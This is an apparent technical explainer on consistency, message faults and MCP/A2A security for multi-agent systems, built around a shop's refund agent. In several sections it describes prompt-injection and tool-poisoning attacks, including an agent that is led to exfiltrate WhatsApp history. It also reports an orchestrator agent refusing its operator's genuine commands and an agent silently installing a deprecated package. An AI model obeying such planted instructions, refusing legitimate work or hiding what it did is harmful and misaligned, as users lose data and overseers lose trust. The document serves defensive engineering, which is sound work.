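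PlanFence can't help if a developer forgets to declare an input or records the wrong link. It can also block legitimate work. When making a new plan took two seconds and its input changed twice a second on average, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. Changes to unrelated items at the same rate blocked none. In the shop, a customer able to keep editing a field that refunds depend on could delay a refund indefinitely, so the shop should lock the details of a claim when it arrives.

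### Attacks between check and use

In another of these trials, an input changed about 9 milliseconds after PlanFence checked it, before the action took effect. Security researchers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". An attacker exploits it by letting the agent check something harmless and then changing it before the agent acts.

A dishonest customer could cause the two-refund race by sending two emails at the same moment. Neither email has to contain an instruction or a false policy, so a prompt-injection filter has nothing to detect. A customer with an online account could also wait until the agent had checked the payout details and then replace them. In ordinary software, attackers often have only milliseconds between the check and the action. An agent may take minutes, and an attacker could perhaps extend that time by attaching a long document for the agent to read.

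Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work. In 56, one tool call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. The researchers identified these opportunities for attack by labelling the tasks by hand, and didn't try to exploit them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on the problem, but reports that one of them showed the gap to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

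Lilienthal and Hong also tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Combining the two tool calls into one worked better, cutting the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of completed runs with such a gap fell from 12% to 8%.

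Shortening the gap between the check and the action makes it harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the system that carries out the action has to make the check as part of the same operation. The shop's refund agent could send the payments server the versions of the balance, time limit and payout details it used to make its decision. The server would lock those records for a few milliseconds and reject the payment if any version had changed. It should also check the agent's permission at the same time, since that can expire after the agent decides.

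### Valid order, senseless result

Serializability guarantees only that the result matches some one-at-a-time order. If the tasks contradict each other, every order may give a bad result.

In Khan's test, four agents wrote to a single shared item, such as an investment plan. A model acting as judge found contradictions in all 90 final texts with S-Bus's version check on, and in 77 of 90 with it off. The check made agents read the latest text and try again, so more of their proposals survived, including one for 65% in shares and another for 60%. Without it, agents overwrote each other, which left fewer conflicting proposals in the final text. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, so the difference between 90 and 77 is less certain than the general finding that a version check can't reconcile opposing proposals.

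Serializability also allows any one-at-a-time order, even one that doesn't match real time. Suppose the manager saves the 14-day rule at noon and a claim for a lamp delivered 20 days ago arrives at 12:05. A serializable system may process the claim as if it had come before the change, and pay it. Strict serializability prevents this by requiring work that starts after a change is complete to come after that change in the order.

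Even then, the inputs may be false or the model may misread them. A planted 60-day limit leads to the same wrong refund whatever order the steps run in. In one of Chen and colleagues' control tests, 2 of 30 decisions were wrong even though nothing changed after planning.

### Choosing a guarantee for each kind of data

A consistency model states when one agent's writes become visible to others, and in what order. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that processor designers have had precise consistency models for decades, while agent memory had no formally defined one in March 2026. They argue that agent memory also needs a rule for what an agent should do when it retrieves conflicting versions. MemClaw follows one such rule by marking the older of two contradictory statements as outdated.

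Khan and Lyu and colleagues have since written formal definitions for their own systems, but there is no common standard. Without a stated model, developers have to guess what they can rely on. One developer might assume that a new rule applies everywhere at once, while another might let agents keep using a cached copy of the rules for an hour.

Yang and colleagues recommend matching the guarantee to the work. Agents that edit the same code may need serializability, while agents in a debate mostly write their own arguments and can manage with less. The shop could choose as follows:

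| Data | Suitable guarantee | How to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund balance | Strict serializability | One database command that checks and subtracts, before payment |
| Shop rules | Strict serializability | Only the manager writes them, and the payments server checks the current version |
| Plans, approvals and summaries | Derivation currency | Links to the input versions, checked before any action that relies on them |
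| Complaints and courier reports | Eventual consistency: all copies agree once updates stop | Agents add dated entries and never overwrite old ones |
| A text that several agents write | One writer at a time | Each agent finishes before the next starts |

The option in the fourth row has the least overhead because agents can add entries without waiting for each other. Software can merge the copies automatically with conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which guarantee that every copy ends up the same, whatever order updates arrive in. This works for complaints because two complaints can both be on file.

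Merging the copies wouldn't protect the refund balance. Two runs could each read a $100 balance in their own copy and each add an $80 refund. The copies would then merge correctly and both show that the shop had paid $160, which is $60 more than the balance.

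## Handling lost, late, repeated and incomplete messages

The shop can pay for the same cracked lamp twice if the payment confirmation is lost and the shop retries, even if it receives only one email about the lamp and all its data is current.

### Delivery guarantees

A sender that gets no reply can't tell whether the receiver did the work, so the designer has to decide which mistake is more acceptable:

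- *At most once.* The sender never repeats a request. Nobody gets paid twice, but a lost request stays lost.
- *At least once.* The sender repeats the request until the receiver acknowledges it. The work gets done unless the sender gives up, but it may get done several times.
- *Effectively once.* The sender repeats the request with the same idempotency key each time, and the receiver carries out only the first request with that key. The request may arrive five times, but the customer gets one payment.

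It also matters when the receiver acknowledges a message. If the refund agent acknowledges a claim as soon as it takes it from the queue, then crashes before paying, the claim is lost. If the agent waits until it has paid, then crashes before acknowledging, the queue gives the claim to another run. The second option is usually better, provided the shop can recognise a claim it has already paid.

Without a key to identify repeated requests, the receiver carries out a request again each time the sender retries it. If a share *q* of replies is lost at random and the sender retries until a reply arrives, the receiver carries out each request 1/(1 − *q*) times on average. If 1% of replies are lost, a shop that means to issue 1,000 refunds of $80 issues about 1,010 and loses about $800.

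Retries can also change the order of messages. If the courier's first report doesn't arrive and the courier resends it after the second, a receiver that keeps the last one to arrive will end up with the older report. A version number on each report lets the receiver ignore the older one. Requests need an expiry time too, because a refund request could wait in the queue for two hours while the customer accepts a replacement.

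### How one claim becomes two refunds

Order 7240 contained a lamp and a mirror at $80 each, so its refundable balance is $160. The lamp arrived cracked.

1. The refund agent takes the claim from the queue, calls `create_refund` and receives the handle `rf_31d4`. It calls `submit_refund` with that handle.
2. The payments server sends the customer $80, which leaves a balance of $80.
3. The connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The run reaches its time limit and ends without acknowledging the claim.
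4. The queue makes the claim available again, and a new run takes it. Shared memory shows no earlier refund because the first run had no outcome to report.
5. The new run calls `create_refund`, receives a different handle and submits it. The server sees that the balance covers $80 and pays again.

The balance check doesn't prevent this because the mirror's $80 was still available. The first handle would have helped only if the second run had reused it. The request number in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't serve as the key either, because MCP requires a client to repeat a call under a new number after a response stream breaks. Under MCP's Streamable HTTP, a server must also treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but here the server had already sent the money.

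The shop needs a key that stays the same across runs. Ordinary software could build it from the order and the item, and the payments tool could accept it as an argument. A key based on the email would be weaker, because a second email about the same lamp would produce a new key.

| Field | Example | What the payments server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | `refund:7240:lamp` | Returns the first result if it has already made this refund |
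| Amount and payee | $80, original card | Rejects the request if the key matches an earlier one but these differ |
| Expiry time | 4 pm today | Refuses to start the payment after this time |
| Claim version | 2 | Rejects a request based on version 1 |
| Correlation identifier | `m-318` | Copies it into the reply, so that the agent can match a late reply to its request |

The key prevents the double payment, and the amount and payee stop anyone from reusing the key for a different payment. The other fields deal with late requests and replies.

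The server has to record the key before it sends any money. If it then crashes, the record shows an unfinished payment that the server can look up with the bank. The server must also keep each key for longer than any message could stay in a queue.

### What A2A and MCP promise

Neither protocol makes repeated requests safe by default:

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | The receiver may use the message identifier to detect it | No key for recognising a repeated tool call |
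| Order of updates | Fixed within streams; no separate rule for callbacks | Each poll or notification returns the task's whole current state |
| Callbacks | At least one attempt; retries optional; duplicates possible | Optional notifications to clients that subscribe |
| Finding a task again | By its identifier, or from a list of the caller's tasks | By its identifier only |
| Cancellation | May not succeed | The server must acknowledge it but doesn't have to stop |

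In A2A, the sender creates the message identifier and the receiving server creates the task identifier, so a repeated `SendMessage` can start a second task if the server doesn't check for duplicates. Some operators add this check themselves. Clix accepts an idempotency key on its A2A server, uses the message identifier if there is no key, and returns the saved reply when both the key and the content match. The Agent Card has no standard field for describing how a server handles duplicates, so the shop would have to ask the courier how its agent handles them.

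A2A Protocol requires an agent to *attempt* to deliver each callback at least once, but allows it to stop trying after repeated failures. A callback can therefore arrive twice or never. Results can also arrive in pieces that the client appends to each other, and the standard fields don't number the pieces. A repeated callback could duplicate a paragraph of the damage report, and a lost one could leave a gap. It is safer to treat a callback as a signal to fetch the complete task with `GetTask`.

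A client that reconnects to a stream may have missed status messages, so the specification forbids relying on messages for critical information. Results should be in artifacts.

If the shop loses a task identifier, it can call `ListTasks`, which version 1.0 introduced. Before that, Ghumare notes, losing the identifier meant losing the work. The shop can filter the list by state and time, but may struggle to match a task to a claim because the courier's server decides which messages to keep in the history. Ghumare also warns that the default task store is in memory, so a restart erases it unless the developer uses a database. Webhook registrations also need persistent storage.

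The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension allows a server to return a task handle only after it has durably created the task. The client should save the handle so that it can resume polling after a crash. If the reply containing the handle is lost, the client can't find the task, because the extension deliberately has no list of tasks. Omitting the list stops one caller from seeing another's tasks, but the client may have to repeat the call and start a second task.

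The server may delete a task after a stated time, and a later poll can then return a "not found" error. The shop must not conclude from this error that no payment happened. A `completed` status also doesn't mean that the refund succeeded, since a tool call that returned an error still counts as completed, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The extension lets a client delete its own records of a task as soon as it requests cancellation. Doing this for a payment would be a mistake, because the server may finish the work anyway.

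The extension does explicitly handle one kind of repeated message. Each question a server asks during a task has a key that the server can't reuse, and the server should ignore a second answer to the same question.

### Faults that agents can and can't see

An idempotency key does not protect against a message that arrives once and on time but with part of its content missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of fault, along with lost and late messages, in more than 29,000 executions.

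They first built a taxonomy of 29 categories from 31 standards, specifications and earlier studies. Twenty categories describe causes lower in the network, such as a broken link or a lost packet. Two describe consequences for the agents' work: failures of coordination, such as a task that nobody receives, and failures of meaning, such as a decision based on old evidence. The remaining seven describe what the receiving agent encounters:

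| Fault | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Late message | The damage report arrives after the deadline |
| Missing message | The refund request never arrives |
| Changed or misassigned meaning | The report describes another customer's parcel |
| Unreadable or incomplete message | The report lacks the scan date |
| Repeated message | The refund request arrives twice |
| Old or out-of-order message | An earlier report replaces a later one |
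| Broken format | The amount is a sentence instead of a number |

The same network problem can cause different message faults, or none. In 3,600 test runs with faults in the lower layers, 36.0% produced none of the tracked symptoms. A fixed delay led to a late message in 58.3% of its runs and a timeout in the other 41.7%. Retries always produced a duplicate message, but duplicate network packets never did so directly because the layers below the agents removed them. So the shop should check its own retry code for the source of double refunds before it blames the network.

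For the main experiment, the researchers identified four points at which to interfere:

- I1, the first assignment of the task, which they left alone because a fault there could stop the work from starting
- I2, a request for an action, such as asking the courier about a parcel
- I3, an observation that comes back, such as the courier's answer
- I4, a handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or decides

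The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a Reddit-style forum, software repair and office work. Three models ran each task in three workflows. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor instructs the worker and checks the evidence itself. The flat workflow is like the sequential one, but the worker's evidence also goes straight to the decision agent.

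Each combination ran three times without faults and three times under each of six faults. One fault dropped a request at I2. The other five affected the evidence at I4 by removing part of it, changing it, replaying an old message, missing a deadline or losing the whole message. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 took effect.

The researchers deliberately put a fault into each of these runs, and 80.2% ended in task failure. The fault had a recorded effect on later work in 89.4% of the runs, though 1,457 of those affected still succeeded. The 80.2% includes tasks that also failed without a fault, and some runs failed only because they lacked required evidence. In one forum task, the final answer was correct but three evidence fields had gone missing. Because every run had a fault, the failure rate doesn't predict how often real systems fail.

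Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, roughly two-thirds of the total. Of these, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the work continued without an immediate sign of trouble:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost entirely or past its deadline | 0% |

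A receiver stops when a whole message is missing because it has nothing to process, but it can carry on with an incomplete message, and a model can easily write a confident decision from what is left. Monitoring that counts only timeouts and errors would miss most failures caused by incomplete messages.

### Why a second path helped more than a different model

The flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks under faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Most of this gap arose because five of the six faults affected the evidence handoff, and the flat workflow had already sent a second copy of the evidence by another route.

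The flat workflow's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others' when the whole handoff was lost, and 41 to 42 points higher when the evidence was changed. In a further comparison with faults in requests and observations, its advantage was less than 0.7 points because both routes depended on the same missing information. A system whose requests get lost more often than its evidence would therefore gain little from a flat workflow.

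Like a second path, a chance to look again can make up for a lost message. In the website administration tasks, of 110 DeepSeek V4 Flash runs in the sequential and hierarchical workflows that lost an observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no other table all failed. In the 110 matching runs that lost the evidence handoff instead, none made another tool call and none succeeded.

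This also helps explain why changing the model helped so little, since no model can work out a tracking number it never received. In 1,408 matched cases, using a different model recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow recovered between 19.3% and 27.0%. The other two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, are fairly small. A stronger model might notice missing fields more often, but it would still need a way to obtain them.

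The second path reduced silent failures much less. They occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential runs, and they made up more than half of the flat workflow's remaining failures.

The most harmful fault also depended on the task. In the flat workflow, changed evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Missing evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repair runs to fail. A team therefore can't rely on results from someone else's system to rank these faults for its own.

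### When the two protections fail

Zhou and colleagues tested two protections in 1,098 further runs. Execution-side protection resends requests that didn't arrive and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the required evidence is present and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

Resending messages and removing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and repeated messages, but had little effect on bad evidence. Checking the evidence raised success from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing and from 50.0% to 100% when an identifier was wrong. Of the 106 failures without protection, the first method recovered 72 and the second recovered the other 34, with no overlap. Both methods reached 100% on faults that closely matched what they look for. A plausible but false description of the damage would probably be harder to catch than a wrong order number.

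Evidence protection also fails if the replacement comes through the same fault. The researchers tested this with 18 runs in each condition, using both protections together:

| Where the fault occurred | Sequential runs that succeeded | Flat runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| First handoff and every replacement | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Every path to the evidence | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

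If the intake agent sends a wrong tracking number, asking it to resend the message would return the same wrong number. This is another reason to take the tracking number from the order database.

Checking evidence is worthwhile even when the final result looks fine. In one set of flat runs with faults and no protection, every task succeeded, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of the runs. Evidence protection removed these errors. Fetching evidence again only after a failed check used two fewer web requests per fault-free run than always fetching it twice.

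### Agents on a home message bus

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, who injected faults deliberately, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered problems while running a home automation system every day, which they describe in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*. An orchestrator agent ran on a Mac mini, a second agent on an Android phone and a third on a small computer that controlled lights, switches and other devices. The agents communicated over MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which a central program, the broker, passes each message to the programs subscribed to its topic.

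The agents had no shared record at first, so they put full copies of their task instructions into messages, and the copies differed within minutes. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its session on the chat app Telegram had no information about it. The researchers added a shared repository in Git, a version control system, so that agents could refer to one version of the instructions and detect conflicting changes. An agent added later kept this record up to date but couldn't issue commands. The researchers didn't measure how much the repository helped.

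In an audit of 100 ordinary commands, every message had all the expected fields, including sender, time and identifier. But the broker also accepted replayed commands, messages with a missing or false sender, and commands that a rogue program sent directly to safety-critical topics. So complete fields are no evidence that a message is genuine, and the receiver also needs to authenticate the sender.

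After these tests, the orchestrator began to treat all MQTT traffic as potentially hostile and refused its operator's genuine commands, so the operator had to confirm them over Telegram. Zhan and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by sending obvious forgeries, without deceiving or taking over any agent. This is evidence that the problem exists, but they saw it in only one system and give no rate, so it is unclear how common it is. The orchestrator's suspicion was fairly reasonable, as it had no way to tell real messages from forged ones.

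The phone agent also shows why timeouts are hard to set. When the phone lost Wi-Fi, it took 35.7 seconds to reconnect over a backup link. A sender with a 30-second timeout could have repeated a command that the phone had already carried out. The backup link was a debugging connection, and the researchers expect an ordinary switch to a mobile network to be faster.

### A receiver's checklist

Ordinary software should make these checks before the message reaches a model, since a model may fill a gap with a guess. For the shop's refund agent, they could look like this:

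1. *Sender.* Verify the sender's credentials or signature instead of relying on the name in the message. Reject forged messages one by one, and give the manager a second channel in case the first becomes unusable.
2. *Required fields.* Reject a claim that lacks its idempotency key, order, item, amount, version or expiry time, and tell the sender which field is missing.
3. *Repeats.* If the key is already on file and the content matches, return the saved result. If the content differs, stop and alert the manager.
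4. *Freshness.* Refuse expired claims and ignore older versions. Get the current balance and time limit from their owners, however recent the message is.
5. *Evidence.* Check that the delivery date and damage report are present and belong to this order. If something is missing or inconsistent, fetch it from the original source. After two failed attempts, hold the claim for the manager without paying or refusing it.
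6. *Unknown outcomes.* After a timeout, ask the payments server what happened to the key. Retry only with the same key, and treat "not found" as unknown if the server might have deleted the record.
7. *Acknowledgement.* Save the outcome first, then acknowledge the claim, so that a crash leads to a repeat that the key can catch.

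## Securing MCP and A2A connections

A message can pass all of the refund agent's checks and still do harm if the shop connected to the wrong server. Securing a connection therefore starts with how the shop finds the other party.

### Finding the right server or agent

Developers often let a coding agent choose which package to install when they want an MCP server, such as one for GitHub. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a study by Glow Labs of real sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent apparently took the package's name from its model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Because the study covered only sessions with an abandoned server, it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

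Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst was in a server that controls a web browser, where one prompt injection could run any command on the developer's machine. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and won't fix the flaws, but the abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads from the npm registry since July 2025. Nobody had seen an attack using these flaws by November 2026.

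Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it may not help. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The shop should keep a list of approved servers, with the publisher, address and version of each, and have ordinary software refuse any other server.

The shop should fetch the Agent Card for the courier's agent from the web domain given in its contract with the courier, because an address in an email could lead to an impostor with a valid card of its own.

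### What a signed Agent Card proves

If the shop downloads the card over an encrypted connection, it already knows that the card came from the courier's domain. A signature is more useful when the card comes from a registry or a cache, or when someone may have altered the file on the courier's website. Under the A2A specification, the shop's software verifies a signed card as follows:

1. It removes the list of signatures from the card, because a signature can't cover itself.
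2. It removes fields that hold only default values and puts the rest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing. Two copies with the same content then produce exactly the same bytes.
3. It reads the key identifier attached to the signature and gets the matching public key, either from its own store of trusted keys or from a web address that the signer may supply.
4. It checks the signature against the bytes. If anyone has changed a field since the courier signed the card, the check fails.

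The third step is the easiest to get wrong. An impostor can create a key, sign a false card with it and put the public key on a website, and the signature will still be mathematically valid. So the shop has to know in advance which key belongs to the courier, or at least which domain may publish it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the courier's key approved the card's exact wording, but not that the agent is honest or can do what the card describes. The courier could sign a card for an agent that misreads half the depot records, or replace the model behind the address without changing the card. A signed skill description can also contain a prompt injection.

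A signature also does not show that the card is current. An old card still passes the check until the courier withdraws the key, so someone who controls a cache could serve an old card and direct the shop to an address the courier no longer uses. The shop can reduce this risk by refusing any card with a lower version number than the last one it accepted.

Some agents also offer an extended card to clients that have logged in. Ghumare lists this among the version 1.0 operations. The shop should check the extended card as carefully as the public one, since it may describe different skills.

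### Granting access with OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. MCP doesn't require a server to have a login, but expects web servers that have one to use OAuth. When the refund agent's client first connects to the payments server, the process goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
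2. The client opens the authorization server's login page in the manager's browser. Its request names the payments server as the intended recipient of the token and lists the permissions it wants, such as issuing refunds.
3. The manager logs in and approves. The browser returns to the client with a short-lived code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches it to every later request.
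5. On each request, the payments server checks that the token is valid, hasn't expired, includes the necessary permission and names this server as the recipient.

Without the recipient check, a hostile server could take a token that the shop had sent it and use it on the payments server.

The July 2026 version of MCP added a check against the "mix-up" attack, which exploits a client's use of multiple servers. Suppose the shop also connects to a delivery-map server that an attacker runs. When the manager starts to log in to the map, the attacker's authorization server redirects the browser to the payments provider's login page. The page is genuine, so the manager logs in. The client receives a code for the payments account but treats it as a code for the map, so it sends the code to the attacker. OAuth clients usually protect codes with a one-time secret, but this client sends the attacker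 the secret too.

To prevent this, the authorization server includes its identifier, the issuer, in the response that carries the code. The client must compare it with the issuer it recorded at the start, and stop if they differ. The Model Context Protocol specification describes the check as a defence that adds little overhead. It works only if the genuine authorization server includes its issuer, and for now clients may still accept a response without one. The maintainers plan to have clients reject such responses in a future version. Clients must also tie their registered credentials to the issuer that granted them, so that a server can't redirect them by naming a new authorization server.

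Few open-source MCP servers used OAuth in 2025. The security company Astrix analysed 5,200 of them that year and found that 88% needed credentials, but only 8.5% used OAuth (reported in Doerrfeld, 2026, *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*). Another 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, which usually work until someone replaces them. Some servers have a legitimate reason not to use OAuth, because under the MCP specification local servers should take credentials from their environment instead.

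Some servers have no working login. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257* explains that the MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database system, had its login turned off by default up to version 3.0.1. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could use all 14 of its tools, including ones that run queries and change tables. The server used its own database credentials for every call, so anyone who connected had the same rights as the server's account.

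In spring 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin scanned a sample of public MCP servers. *The security problem nobody is talking about* (Mohiuddin, 2026) reports that about 15% had at least one debug or admin page open without a login. Mohiuddin doesn't give the sample size, and an open debug page may be less serious than an open payments tool.

A login also doesn't keep customers' data apart. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* lists a flaw in the MCP server for Asana's project-management software that exposed data between about 1,000 customer organisations for 34 days. There were no reports of anyone exploiting it.

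### Hostile tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is an attack that hides instructions in a server's tool descriptions. The model reads the description of every listed tool, so the agent may follow these instructions even if it never calls the poisoned tool.

*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. The user had approved both servers connected to the agent, a genuine WhatsApp server and one that offered a random fact of the day. The second server later changed its description to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number through the WhatsApp server, which worked as designed.

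The MCPTox benchmark of August 2025 measured how often such attacks worked, using 1,312 hostile cases based on 45 real servers. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* reports that they succeeded more than 60% of the time against several of the 20 agents tested. The highest rate was 72.8%, against an agent that ran on o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

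In a more recent study, OX Security, which sells software security tools, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, tool poisoning or prompt injection appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, and code that ran during installation or loading appeared in 16%. These percentages cover only the flagged servers, so they can't be used to estimate how many MCP servers are hostile overall.

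### Tools that change after approval

A client can detect a changed description by pinning it. When the manager approves a tool, the client computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data:

*h* = Hash(server identity, tool name, description, argument schema)

The client recomputes each tool's hash every time it downloads the tool list. If a hash has changed, the client withholds that tool until the manager approves the new version. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes a free tool, mcp-context-protector, that pins a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates.

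Pinning would have caught the change in the random-fact server, but it doesn't protect against a tool that is malicious from the start. OX found that 82% of malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it saw. Someone therefore has to read the tool's whole description, including the text attached to each argument, before approving it for the first time.

A server can also change what a tool does while its description stays the same. OX reported that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't check the code. The shop can pin the version of a server it runs itself, but it has to trust the operator of a remote one.

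Sensitive agents are safer when they connect only to the servers they need. If the refund agent connects only to the payments server and the courier, a hostile map server can't put text directly into the agent's context window.

An extension called MCP Apps now also lets servers send interactive pages for the host to display. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that attackers could use these pages for phishing, because users may trust a form that appears inside their usual assistant. The extension isolates each page from the rest of the application and requires tools to declare their page templates in advance, so a host can inspect them. Even with these protections, a page can still ask the user for a password.

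### What the stateless version leaves to developers

Zavodchik and colleagues say that the July 2026 version removes protocol-level session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but that developers now have to build important security boundaries themselves. Kale (2026) likewise argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that enforcement has moved from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

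This is partly true, but the change is smaller than it sounds. Careful developers already checked each request because the older rules forbade servers to use a session as proof of identity, but the new version exposes developers who did not.

The payments server's handle `rf_20c9` ends in four hexadecimal digits, which allow only 65,536 values. With 500 refunds open, about one in 131 random guesses would match one. Using 128 random bits would make guessing impractical, but wouldn't protect a handle that an agent saved in shared memory or sent to another tool. The server should therefore store the owner, the order and an expiry time with each handle, and compare them with the caller's token on every call.

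*State that the client returns.* When a server asks for something in the middle of a call, it can include a block of data called `requestState`, which the client sends back with the answer. In the Model Context Protocol's example, a server asks for permission to delete three files, and the state contains a step number and the file names in Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse. If a real server trusted such data, a dishonest client could get approval for three files and then send back a different list.

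The server can prevent this by adding a message authentication code, which it computes with a secret key *k*:

code = MAC(*k*, state, user, call arguments, expiry time)

If the client changes any of these, the code no longer matches. A client can still send the same valid state twice, so a payment also needs an idempotency key. The code also doesn't prove that a person gave the answer, because a compromised client could fill in "yes" itself. For large refunds, the payments provider could ask the manager directly through its own website.

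*Cached tool lists.* A server now marks each tool list with whether different users may share it, as well as a time limit. Suppose the manager's list includes a tool for raising the refund limit. If the server wrongly marks that list as shareable, a gateway (a program that relays requests for several agents) could give it to the intake agent. That agent would then see a tool it shouldn't, and could call it if the server relied on the list to control access. The server therefore has to check permission on every call, even for tools it left off the agent's own list.

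Sharing cached lists can also spread a hostile description to every user of a gateway. Clients may keep the old copy until it expires, even after the operator removes the description. The server sets the cache lifetime, so clients should enforce their own maximum. They should also check cached lists against the pinned hash.

Each web request must now state its method and tool name in headers, so that a gateway can route or block it without reading the body. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and `submit_refund` in the body. The specification requires servers to reject such a mismatch, but if a server skips this check, the request can get past the gateway's block. The shop should therefore test the check on every server it uses.

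### Commands that start local servers

MCP also has a local transport. With it, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, using a command in the configuration. In April 2026, OX Security claimed that this design was a systemic flaw because it lets applications run arbitrary commands.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how researchers tested GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own local MCP server. They found that it would run any command they entered, even when no MCP server started, and traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. They reported problems to more than 30 projects, which led to ten entries rated high or critical in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. They also ran commands on six companies' live services.

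Anthropic called the behaviour expected and argued that it wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user can approve or refuse the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, and said that developers were responsible for securing their code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to discover and fix the same problem.

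Anthropic's argument works for a developer's own laptop, where the person who edits the configuration could run the command anyway, but not for a web application that lets other people fill in the command. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* explains that LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many models, let a logged-in user add an MCP server with any command and ran that command on the host without checking it. The developers have fixed the flaw.

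OX Security therefore found serious flaws in applications, but its estimate of 200,000 servers at risk probably includes many where no outsider can set the command. A safer default in the official code would still have prevented many of these mistakes. The shop can avoid the problem by letting only an administrator choose the command, from a fixed list. OX also recommends running servers in a sandbox without access to the whole disk, which would limit the damage from a bad choice.

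### Ordinary bugs in official servers

Akamai's researchers looked at how servers connect to the databases and cloud services behind them. In Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, they describe using an automated tool with AI support to review about 300 official MCP servers. They found flaws in three projects:

| Project | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | A caller could insert database commands, although the server checked each query | Fixed in version 0.6.1 |
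| Apache Pinot | No login by default; severity 10 out of 10 | Affected versions end at 3.0.1 |
| Alibaba RDS | The server gave out data about the database without a login | Alibaba declined to fix it |

PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)* reports Alibaba's refusal. Three projects in 300 is 1%, but this isn't a reliable flaw rate because an automated review can miss flaws and Akamai looked only at back-end connections. Official servers also probably get more care than the thousands that individuals publish.

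Upgrading to a patched version doesn't always protect users, because the new protection may be off by default. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases couldn't check the host named in a request, which left it open to DNS rebinding, an attack that changes the address behind a domain name so that a web page can reach an internal service. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that version 0.25.0 added a setting for permitted hosts. By default, the setting allows every host, and the server prints a warning when it starts.

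### Protocol pivoting

Mohiuddin found another flaw in the same Google toolbox and similar ones in servers from several unrelated organisations. Most were server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider can't reach, such as an internal database or the service that gives out a cloud machine's credentials.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, summarises the update that Mohiuddin published in October. The table also includes a flaw at the security company Rapid7, which Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, describes:

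| Organisation | What Mohiuddin found | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led | Fixed in version 1.5.0 |
| JPMorgan Chase | One of two tools that fetch documents accepted any web address | Fixed |
| Weaviate, a database company | A module for Google services could send requests to other hosts | Fixed |
| DINUM, France's digital directorate | The server for the national open-data platform fetched addresses from outside without proper checks | Fixed |
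| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Fixed |
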